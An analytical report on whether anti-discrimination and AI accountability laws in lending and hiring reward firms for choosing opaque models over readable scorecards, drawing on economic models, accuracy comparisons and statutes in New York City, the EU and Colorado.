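# Do accountability rules reward choosing less legible AI designs?

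## What the question means and how such an incentive would work

A company that wants software to screen loan applicants can choose between different designs. One is a ten-line points table that adds points for each year in the current job, deducts some for each missed payment, and approves everyone whose total passes a threshold. A clerk could work out any result by hand. Another is a boosted-tree model with 500 variables, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Nobody can practically follow one application through all the trees, but the model may predict defaults a little better than the table.

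Whichever the company picks, it has to answer for the results. Anti-discrimination statutes, audits and lawsuits give outsiders ways to find and punish a bad decision rule, and a bad rule is easier to prove when someone can read it. Accountability rules could therefore make the points table the riskier choice. They may not, though, because some laws require a lender to give reasons for a refusal, and those are easy to get from a table. Similar choices arise in hiring, medical devices and content moderation (how online platforms remove or demote posts), and for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model produces written reasoning while working on a task, before its answer, and an investigator can read it.

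### Legible to whom

A design is legible if a competent outsider can read its decision rule and trace it from input to output. It is opaque if no outsider can practically do this, because the rule is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. This distinction is separate from whether a system is rule-based, meaning people wrote its conditions and weights, or learned, meaning a fitting procedure derived them from data.

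A learned system can be perfectly legible. A statistician can fit the weights of the ten-line table to past repayment records, round them to whole numbers and print the result on a card. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, gives an example of a classifier that people can interpret directly: a short decision list, made up of a few if-then conditions in a fixed order. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reported having worked on many applications and not yet having found a high-stakes one that needed a fully black-box model.

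Rules that people wrote can also be opaque. New York City assigns pupils to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules and random lottery numbers. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) report in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the city does not disclose the process to parents, and that officials defend the secrecy by citing trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the system.

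How well opacity protects a company depends on the kind of opacity. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, observes that court orders can deal with proprietary secrecy and experts can deal with ordinary complexity, but that some systems are opaque by nature and may need new forms of explanation, or perhaps should not make the decision at all. A secret points table protects its owner only until a judge orders its disclosure, while a model with five hundred variables and several hundred trees is still hard to read after it is disclosed.

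How legible a design is also depends on who reads it. Weller distinguishes the developer who wants to debug a system, the user who wants to predict it or challenge one decision, the expert or regulator who has to audit it after something goes wrong, and society at large. Eli Talbert, a data scientist, separates only regulators from the people a system scores. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), he argues that regulators should see a system's design, training data and outcomes, but that the people it scores may use the same details to raise their scores without becoming better risks. An applicant who never sees the ten-line points table gains little from its brevity, but an expert who obtains it through a lawsuit or an inspection will understand it at once.

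Companies can also explain an opaque model's outputs without making the model itself legible. In a post-hoc explanation, a separate method gives a simplified account of an output after the model produces it, such as a list of the four variables that seem to have counted most against an applicant. These explanations can expose flaws, as when one revealed that an image classifier described by Weller told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But an explanation can also serve the company more than the person who receives it, and people accept very weak reasons. In a 1978 experiment that Weller recounts, researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason and 93% of the time when they added only that they had to make copies. An outcome audit needs no explanation, because it tests a system by its results across groups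 or cases without examining its internals.

### What an outsider has to prove

Much of the law at issue concerns discrimination, which American law divides into two main forms. Disparate treatment is discrimination by intent or by explicit use of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. European law has near equivalents in direct and indirect discrimination, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. Computer scientists often reduce disparate treatment to the use of a protected variable. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) warns against this simplification because legal compliance depends on context.

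*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the three steps of a disparate impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that the decision process has produced a disparity. The firm then justifies the process. The plaintiff can respond with a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another process that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparity.

For the lender choosing software, the two theories differ mostly in the evidence they require. An outcome audit can start a disparate impact case against either system, because the auditor needs only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Proof of disparate treatment usually has to come from the rule itself, or from what people wrote and said while making it. If the points table has a line that deducts points for being a woman, anyone who reads the table will notice it. A model that reaches much the same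 result through forty correlated variables out of 500 has no such line, and it is far harder to trace the result to anyone's decision.

American credit regulation has recently moved towards the theory that needs this second kind of proof. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, removed disparate impact from its lending rule with effect from 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already turned its supervision towards direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The change follows an executive order of April 2025 that, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, directs agencies across the government to do the same. The change may not last, because the rule does not settle whether the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact, and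 courts have consistently found that it does, as *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) points out. Meanwhile, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026), the risk for lenders shifts from statistical outcomes towards how they make and document decisions. Readable documentation then becomes stronger evidence, both against a lender whose decision rule is bad and in favour of one whose rule is sound.

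### Coverage, duties and exposure

Law can favour one design over another in three ways. The first is through coverage, which is whether a law applies to a system at all. A statute that defined its subject as machine learning would cover a boosted-tree model but not a points table written by credit officers, even though both are used to refuse loans. Coverage can also depend on who owns the system. Black and colleagues note that American fair-lending law applies to institutions that provide credit directly but not to vendors of credit scores.

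Duties to test, document, explain and register will often cost a covered organisation more if its design is opaque, which gives it a reason to choose a legible one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. A lender using a points table can read off the lines on which the applicant lost the most points, while one using boosted trees needs a post-hoc explanation and some assurance that the explanation is right. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, concludes that this requirement makes lenders cautious about algorithmic tools and may lead them to favour more interpretable models.

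Exposure is the chance that someone finds and proves a violation, multiplied by what the violation then costs. It depends heavily on who looks for violations. Black and colleagues contrast employment law, where the federal agency relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer has wronged them, with lending, where supervisors send examiners into institutions whether or not they suspect anything. A rejected job applicant who cannot see how the software decides may never learn that there is something to complain about, whereas a bank examiner can ask for the model and its test results. The same opaque software could therefore hide violations better in employment than in lending.

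### The choice as a calculation

Economists have a standard way of thinking about exposure. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it back to Bentham and credit Gary Becker's article of 1968 with the first formal statement. A person or firm weighs the gain from an act against the sanction and the chance of incurring it. For the choice between two designs this gives:

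net value = B − C − p × L

B is the system's yearly value to the firm, minus the cost of building and running it. C is the cost of complying with the law, p is the chance that someone proves a violation during the year, and L is the loss to the firm if that happens. The figures below are invented. Amounts of money are in millions a year, and L = 10 for both designs.

| | B | C | p | p × L | Net value |
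|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible points table | 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 6 |
| Opaque boosted-tree model | 10.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 7.2 |

The firm picks the opaque model, although its duties under the law cost twice as much. To see when this happens in general, subtract one row from the other. The opaque design brings an extra benefit (0.2 here) and an extra compliance cost (1), and it lowers p by some amount (0.20). Its lead over the legible design is then:

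extra benefit − extra compliance cost + (reduction in p) × L

Opacity is advantageous when this sum is positive, meaning the saving in exposure exceeds the extra compliance cost minus the extra benefit. In the example, the saving is 0.20 × 10 = 2, which exceeds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The same sum separates the law's effect from what the firm would have done anyway. With no law, C and p × L vanish and the opaque model leads by 0.2 million on its benefit alone. Adding the duties puts the points table ahead by 0.8 million, and adding exposure as well puts the opaque model ahead by 1.2 million. The law therefore widens the opaque model's lead by 1 million, because the saving in exposure is larger than the extra compliance cost. Strictly speaking, accountability rules reward opacity whenever that is the case. Even when they don't, a firm may choose the opaque model because it predicts better, and even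 when they do, it may stay with the table. A design outside the law's coverage carries neither C nor p × L.

Most of the theory assumes the state sets p by spending money on detection. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, objected that violators also spend money to avoid detection, and have more reason to as penalties rise. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to a violator facing a $100,000 fine and $2,000 to one facing a $200,000 fine. A legislature that raises L to force better systems on lenders therefore also makes the opaque model's 20-point reduction in p more valuable to them.

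One of Sanchirico's forms of avoidance, "evidence non-creation", resembles choosing an unreadable model. It means keeping an incriminating document from ever existing, as when lawyers tell clients not to put things in writing. Union Pacific, which faced litigation over accidents at railway crossings, instructed its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". The practice has drawbacks, since people who keep no notes forget what they agreed and have to redo work. A lender that cannot read its own model has a similar problem when the model goes wrong and nobody notices. The comparison is imperfect because Sanchirico writes mainly about people who know they have broken the law, though he adds that the innocent also put some resources, on a smaller scale, into avoiding wrongful liability. A lender that chooses boosted trees need not have any violation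 in mind for its p to fall.

The 0.30 is the most doubtful of the invented figures. It combines the chance that the points table breaks the law with the chance that someone proves it, and a legible rule is easier for its owner to check too. In the 35 interviews that Black and colleagues conducted, participants described lenders checking a model's variables for protected traits and close stand-ins for them, and one regulator had often seen the variables sorted into green, yellow and red lists. A ten-line table is quicker to check and correct this way than a model with 500 variables. If the review brought p for the table below 0.18, the table would be the better choice even in this example. Judges could also encourage legible designs. Selbst and colleagues, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, argued in 2024 that if courts showed they were willing to examine design choices closely, designers would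 build more transparently to save on litigation costs.

### What would count as evidence

Arithmetic like this shows only that the incentive could exist. Cofone and Strandburg argue that designers may choose technically opaque systems for tasks that transparent ones could do nearly as well, because disclosure costs the decision-maker money and hurts its reputation, while the public gets most of the benefit. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) formally models a related conflict between a designer and an overseer who sees only a simplified description. Whether actual laws create this incentive, and whether firms respond to it, are empirical questions.

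A difference in the rules is the easiest thing to check. The text of a statute shows whether it covers only one of two designs that do the same job, or imposes more duties on one than the other.

A difference in enforcement is harder to establish, because undetected violations leave no record. A long list of lawsuits against legible systems could mean that their violations are easier to detect, or that such systems are more common or worse. Useful evidence would compare legible and less legible systems with similar faults by how often the faults were detected, who found them, and what consequences the owners faced.

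The hardest thing to show is that designers respond to the incentive, because firms have at least three other reasons to prefer an opaque system. The most obvious is better accuracy, but that would explain a move from the points table to boosted trees only where the trees predict better.

Protection from gaming is another reason to keep a scoring rule hard to read. Talbert considers gaming a serious concern when the people being scored have strong incentives to beat the system, when they have the technical capacity to work out how their inputs affect the result, and when what the system measures differs from the outcome it is meant to achieve. Talbert finds that credit scoring meets all three conditions. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming more narrowly, excluding applicants who respond to the published criteria by becoming better credit risks. They add that many criteria, such as age, are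 impossible or too costly to change, though they accept that a complicated model is harder to game than a simple one. Both accounts still allow disclosure to a regulator or auditor, so the fear of gaming is a poor reason for keeping an examiner from reading the rule.

The last reason to withhold details is trade secrecy, which lets a developer recover its investment before competitors copy the product. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when a public body has already paid for the design under contract, or when the developer's advantage rests on data it gathered cheaply in the course of other business. Like the concern about gaming, it applies only to particular people, in this case competitors, and an oversight body can receive the details in confidence.

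In a convincing case, for example, a lender would replace its points table with a boosted-tree model after liability for the table's contents increased, even though the table had been predicting defaults about as well as the alternatives. Similar lenders not affected by the change would keep their tables. The lender could have shown its old table to an examiner in confidence but would have chosen to retire it instead.

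## What economic models and accuracy tests say about simple models

If boosted trees usually predict much better than a readable model, accuracy explains most of a lender's choice to buy them, and the law could explain little. If the readable model does nearly as well, a lender that still buys the trees probably has a motive besides accuracy, possibly a legal one.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

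Blattner, Nelson and Spiess built an economic model of this choice in *Unpacking the Black Box* (first circulated in 2021, last revised in May 2024). A lender wants a scoring model that predicts repayment accurately. A regulator also wants accuracy, but cares about something the lender ignores as well, such as gaps between racial groups or losses in a recession. The regulator cannot examine the lender's full model, because it has too many parameters or the lender keeps it secret. The regulator sees only a summary, made by regressing the model's scores on a handful of variables. This summary is a post-hoc explanation of the whole model rather than of one decision.

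The regulator moves first and announces what weights the summary must show. The lender can then pick any model whose summary shows those weights. It follows the regulator's instructions exactly on the variables in the summary and does as it likes with everything else. A more complex model therefore gives the lender both better predictions and some freedom from oversight.

The regulator could instead ban complex models and allow only a linear score on a few variables. That gives it full control, since the summary and the model are now the same thing, but the score loses every useful pattern outside those variables. When the two sides disagree about the right score for an applicant, the regulator does better by permitting complex models if

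unexplained part of (lender's score − regulator's score) < unexplained part of regulator's score

Each side of the inequality is the average squared error remaining after the best linear regression. The regression uses the summary's variables on the left side and the simple model's variables on the right. The inequality requires the disagreement to be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal score.

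In one of the paper's examples, which uses invented numbers, a lender knows whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether the applicant has a credit line secured on a home. The lender and the regulator agree about past defaults, which are all that the summary covers. The regulator wants the credit line to lower the score by 10 points, because it expects these borrowers to do badly in a recession. If a ban on complex models leaves only past defaults in the score, these borrowers' scores are 10 points too high for the regulator. If the lender would subtract 6 points under a complex model, the scores are only 4 points too high, and the ban is wasteful. If the lender would add 5 points, they are 15 points too high, and the ban is better. If the summary also covered the credit line, the regulator could require the 10-point reduction and would not need a ban.

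A ban can even create a conflict. Suppose a vendor builds a diagnostic tool for its own sample of patients, and a hospital with a different mix of patients wants to use it. A flexible model can be accurate for each type of patient, so the mix doesn't matter. If the ban forces the vendor to leave out a variable, such as an existing heart condition, the weights on the remaining variables become a compromise between types of patient that suits one mix better than the other.

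### The test on credit files

The three economists applied the model to about 300,000 American credit-bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the files, using 518 variables to predict default within two years, and tested them on the rest. They inferred minority status from names and addresses. Their simulated lender approved everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the summaries also covered five variables.

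| Scoring model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

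The general summary uses the variables that best predict repayment, as standard explanation tools roughly do. The targeted one uses the variables that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority, and it nearly closes the approval gap. According to the paper's introduction, the simple model reduces that gap by only 1.0 point, but according to the results table, it reduces the gap *to* 1.0 point, or to 1.8 if the lender sets the weights. Either way, the figures in the table mean that the simple model removes well over half of the original gap. On average scores, the regulator's simple model does slightly better than the targeted trees, but its main weakness is accuracy.

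A second test assumed that the regulator was worried about a recession in which a group of recently rejected applicants would all default. In that recession, the unregulated trees had a slightly higher error than the regulator's own five-variable model, 0.178 against 0.175. With a targeted summary, the trees' error fell to 0.156. The case for allowing complex models therefore depends on whether the regulator can impose the right summary.

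The five-variable model is also a very weak baseline, since it predicts worse than a commercial credit score used on its own, which had an error of 0.1031. The appendix has a fairer comparison, between methods that all use the 518 variables. Boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.867 and a plain logistic regression 0.863, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above one who defaulted. On squared error, a linear model with all the variables closes about 85% of the gap between the lender's five-variable model and the trees. So most of the simple model's loss in accuracy came from leaving variables out, and only a little from being linear. A 518-line points table is long, but an expert with a spreadsheet can trace any applicant's score through it.

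The model also leaves out the cost of inspection, which *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) includes. A regulator can cheaply check that a model belongs to an approved class of simple functions, but has to spend more to judge whether a complex model's disparities are acceptable given the data behind it. This favors simple models when an agency is short of staff. The extra spending can still be worthwhile, because a regulator who looks only at outcomes may punish a lender for results caused by a bad economy rather than by its model.

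### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simple models are hardly less accurate than black boxes on many problems. She limits the claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors and informs bail and parole decisions in American courts. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that could do the same job. The resulting list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. Its rates of correct and false predictions are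 similar to those of COMPAS. The first rule explicitly uses sex, though Rudin lists that variable as optional.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable additive model and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. In an earlier project on failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and refitting the models.

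Rudin has a theory of why this happens so often. A finite dataset usually allows many models of almost equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and the search can be hard. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Solving problems of this kind can take enormous computing time without a clever algorithm, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts who can build such simple models. A firm may therefore buy an opaque model because that is easier.

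Opacity may also be the only thing a company has to sell. Few courts would pay a licence fee for three lines of rules, and Rudin argues that companies charging for each prediction could lose their profits if customers used readable models. COMPAS is opaque only because the company keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that outsiders could read it if the company published it. The company also bears none of the harm when a mistyped entry keeps someone in prison. Companies would have this motive even without the threat of lawsuits, and Rudin thinks only policy can counter it, such as a duty to report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

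Most of these examples come from Rudin's own projects, so tests by other people are stronger evidence here. Several involve the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results, so a reader can see, for instance, how the score changes as income rises. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that it performs competitively with random forests and with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on several standard datasets. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a neural network with a readable effect for each variable did about as well as its black-box counterpart. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but notes that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tabular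 data, which makes matching a neural network easier than matching boosted trees.

A newer kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model, may widen the gap again. It is a large neural network that developers train on many tables and then apply to new ones. According to *TabTune* (2025), these models typically beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, with averages of 85–88% against 83–86%. Without any training on the specific task, the lead is about 1.5 to 2.5 points. *TabTune* suggests that boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems in a single domain, because they are simpler and cheaper to run. A big lender's repayment records fit that description fairly well. Readable versions of tabular foundation models are also appearing. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one from 2024, GAMformer,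 which produces an additive model in a single pass.

For credit and other tabular decisions, then, opaque models seem to add at most a few points of accuracy, and sometimes none. Even a small gain may be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers, but none of these comparisons converts accuracy into profit. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains and that readability is harder even to define. Her group built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and it is roughly as accurate as the original black box. A person can see which sparrow's throat the network used for comparison, but can't work out the result by hand as they could with a points table. Better prediction is therefore a much more plausible reason to choose an opaque design for a device that reads scans than for a credit model.

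### When people can game the rule

Rudin is unconvinced by the worry that people will game scores. She argues that a score people can game was probably badly designed, since raising a credit score should mean becoming a better credit risk. Talbert, in The Regulatory Review, points out that an industry already raises people's credit scores without making them more creditworthy. Who is right depends on which variables the score uses.

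*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses an employer that pays a fixed wage and cannot observe talent directly. The employer looks at two features of each applicant. One, such as a programming course, makes people more productive and is easier for talented applicants to acquire. The other, such as choice of web browser, merely correlates with talent and is very easy to fake. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know that their browser counts. Browser choice then helps the employer identify talented applicants, so they have less reason to take the course.

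If the employer publishes the rule, everyone switches to the right browser, and browser choice no longer predicts talent. Talented applicants must then put more effort into the course to stand out. If they find it much easier than other applicants do, only they take it, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If they find it only slightly easier, both groups take it and the employer can't separate them, but the employer still gains if the course raises productivity enough. Publishing the rule can be most attractive when the browser was a very good predictor, because talented applicants had then been putting the least effort into the course.

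The applicants have to make all this effort, and in most cases where the employer prefers publication, the applicants would be better off with secrecy. The employer also gains only if the score includes a feature worth investing in. A score built entirely on things like which browser an applicant uses would stop working once published.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment on how much a score loses in practice. It involved 1,557 people in Kenya, where digital lenders already score borrowers by how they use their phones. An app recorded participants' phone use and paid them according to what it predicted about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone the app classified as a high earner.

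The researchers first paid participants to change particular habits, to measure how hard each habit was to fake. People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and the average length of their calls than its variability. The team then fitted scoring rules to predict well after people had reacted to them, in effect by giving less weight to habits that are easy to fake. When participants learned how the rules worked, standard learned rules lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the team's rules lost about 8%.

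Most of the damage from disclosure was therefore avoidable without secrecy. The usual practice of hiding the rule and refitting it from time to time did badly in the team's simulations, and sometimes the rule never stabilized. Still, a lender might want to avoid an 8% loss, and real borrowers might try harder to game the rule, since the rewards in the study were small compared with a loan. The finding about call lengths also partly supports firms that regard complexity as protection, since the more complicated measures were harder to fake.

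### Where liability would enter

None of this research measures how existing law affects a firm's choice of design. The lender in *Unpacking the Black Box* obeys whatever limits the regulator sets, and no plaintiff examines its model. The employer that Wang and colleagues describe has no regulator. Gillis and colleagues include sanctions, but use them to work out which rules a regulator should adopt and when it should check compliance.

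In the calculation for the two lending systems, the accuracy tests help estimate only the extra benefit of the opaque model. For tabular data that benefit looks small, so a lender that chooses the opaque model may have other motives, but the tests don't show that avoiding liability is one of them. A lender that uses a tree-based model it hardly needs may be hiding something from an examiner, or it may have no one on staff who could build the points table. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the law demands of each design, which varies by industry.

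## Hiring rules compared: which screening tools are covered and what must be shown

An employer has 400 applications for a customer-service job and time for 40 interviews. Its recruiters could write a checklist that gives three points for a relevant licence and one for each year of experience up to five, and subtracts four for an employment gap of more than a year. Simple software would add up the points. Or the employer could buy a ranking model that a vendor trained on past employees' CVs to predict who will stay at least two years. The model uses several hundred features of each CV, too many for anyone to practically trace how it produced a ranking. Both tools pick 40 of the 400 applicants, but several laws treat them differently.

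### New York City: who set the weights

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The statutory definition, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, covers computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produce a score, classification or recommendation. "Data analytics" could mean almost anything, so which tools the law covers depends heavily on the implementing rules.

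The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the phrase to techniques that make a prediction or classification and "for which a computer at least in part identifies the inputs", their relative importance and, if applicable, other parameters. The aim must be to improve accuracy. The ranking model needs an audit, but the checklist appears not to, because recruiters chose every line and weight and the software only adds up the score.

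It is harder to tell whether the rule covers a readable learned scorecard. Suppose an analyst keeps the checklist's three items but replaces the recruiters' points with weights fitted to past employees' length of stay. A computer set the weights, but people chose the inputs. An employer could argue that the rule joins the two with "and", so read literally it requires the computer to have helped with both. The city could reply that fitted weights are what it meant to regulate. On either reading, coverage depends on where the weights came from. A 2,000-line rulebook that consultants wrote by hand and kept secret would be exempt from the audit, just as the checklist is.

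An earlier draft had a third condition, about cross-validation or training data. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* explains that the department widened coverage by dropping it. The change brought in more learned tools but no hand-weighted ones.

Even a learned tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer in the example picks its 40 interviewees by rank alone, so the law applies. If it gave equal weight to the rank, a work test and a recruiter's score, the rank would not outweigh the other two and the law would not apply. Littler's *New York City Adopts Final Regulations on Use of AI in Hiring* warns that others may challenge an employer's decision to exempt itself, and advises employers to keep documents that support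 it.

The audit measures the tool's outcomes. For each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In one of the rules' worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" puts 64.2% of Hispanic applicants and 37.5% of white applicants above the median, so the impact ratio for white applicants is 0.58. The employer must publish such figures on its website, but the rules set no minimum ratio. Nobody has to examine how the model works, so boosted trees should cost about as much to audit as a fitted scorecard.

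Publication creates some legal risk. The city based its calculations on federal guidelines that have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so a published ratio of 0.58 gives a rejected applicant initial evidence for a disparate impact case. The checklist's penalty for career gaps might produce an equally low ratio, but no outsider would have the figures.

### Employers who decide for themselves

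An outsider cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score, or whether it uses one at all. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 legally required notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the other websites, since an employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool.

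The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city received two complaints in two years. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them.

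Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost more than half a million dollars. But there were only two complaints in two years, so an employer was very unlikely to be fined. An employer that preferred the ranking model had little reason to switch to the checklist, because it could keep the model and post nothing. That may change, because the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

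### The European Union: rules that people wrote

The EU's AI Act uses a similar distinction to set the scope of the whole statute. Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that older definitions of AI emphasised the simulation of human intelligence, while newer ones, including the Act's, emphasise autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. To count as an AI system under the Act, a system must infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", a description that fits the checklist well.

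Herbosch argues for drawing the line here because developers could typically understand their traditional programs, while the results of learned systems are often hard to predict and explain. But the line also puts a three-item scorecard with fitted weights in the same class as a neural network.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition soften this a little by excluding basic data processing, classical heuristics and very simple predictions, such as using a historical average as a forecast. They also exclude some established uses of linear and logistic regression. If that exception applied to hiring, an employer could avoid the Act by choosing a short fitted scorecard over boosted trees. This would reward legibility unusually directly. But the guidelines discuss regression in connection with traditional optimisation methods, and they don't bind the courts, so an employer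 that relied on them for a tool that ranks people would be taking a risk.

The ranking model, by contrast, falls in the Act's high-risk category, which includes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Its provider must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make the system transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. A provider could meet the transparency and explanation duties more easily with a readable model, so among learned tools the Act does favour legible ones.

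These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for hiring tools, to December 2027 at the latest. The duties do not cover the checklist, but European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions however the software works, so those restrictions still apply to an employer that lets the checklist alone decide whom to reject.

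### Colorado and California: software that scores people

Colorado has moved away from the European approach. Its 2024 act would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. But it covers more kinds of software.

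The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output", such as a score or ranking, for a decision about a person. That includes the checklist if recruiting software adds the points and ranks the applicants. The law exempts calculators, as well as spreadsheets "that require human analysis and do not use machine learning". The checklist would therefore probably be exempt if an employer kept it in an ordinary spreadsheet and had a recruiter go through the totals, but few employers with thousands of applicants will want to work that way.

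Colorado's law also covers tools with much less influence over the decision than New York's does. The output only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. An early draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of an employer that weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. Colorado requires the employer to disclose this, but New York's law would not cover the tool. The final rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, presume that a score materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), employers can rebut the presumption only with evidence about the person who decided, such as what else they considered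 and how much time they had.

The duties are the same for both tools, but they are easier to meet with the checklist. The employer must give notice beforehand and, within 30 days of a rejection, describe in plain language the part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable, by someone who can understand the principal factors behind the score. The reviewer needs only the applicant's points to understand a checklist score, but the vendor has to supply a post-hoc explanation for a score from the ranking model.

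The August draft of the rules went further than the statute. It required employers to state the specific principal reasons for a rejection, disclose any inferences behind them, and name any factor that led to automatic denial. An employer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would have been in breach, which would have been a serious problem for anyone using a model they could not read. Partly in response to business groups, the department revised the draft before adopting the final version. Commenting on the October revision for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) still complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions went beyond the statute.

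Explanations can also increase an employer's legal exposure, and a checklist may increase it more than a model. A woman who learns that she lost four points for a two-year career gap knows which criterion to challenge. Someone rejected by the model might learn only that it predicted a short stay based on her employment history. The statute also lets employers withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant, and a vendor's model is more likely to contain trade secrets than a checklist is.

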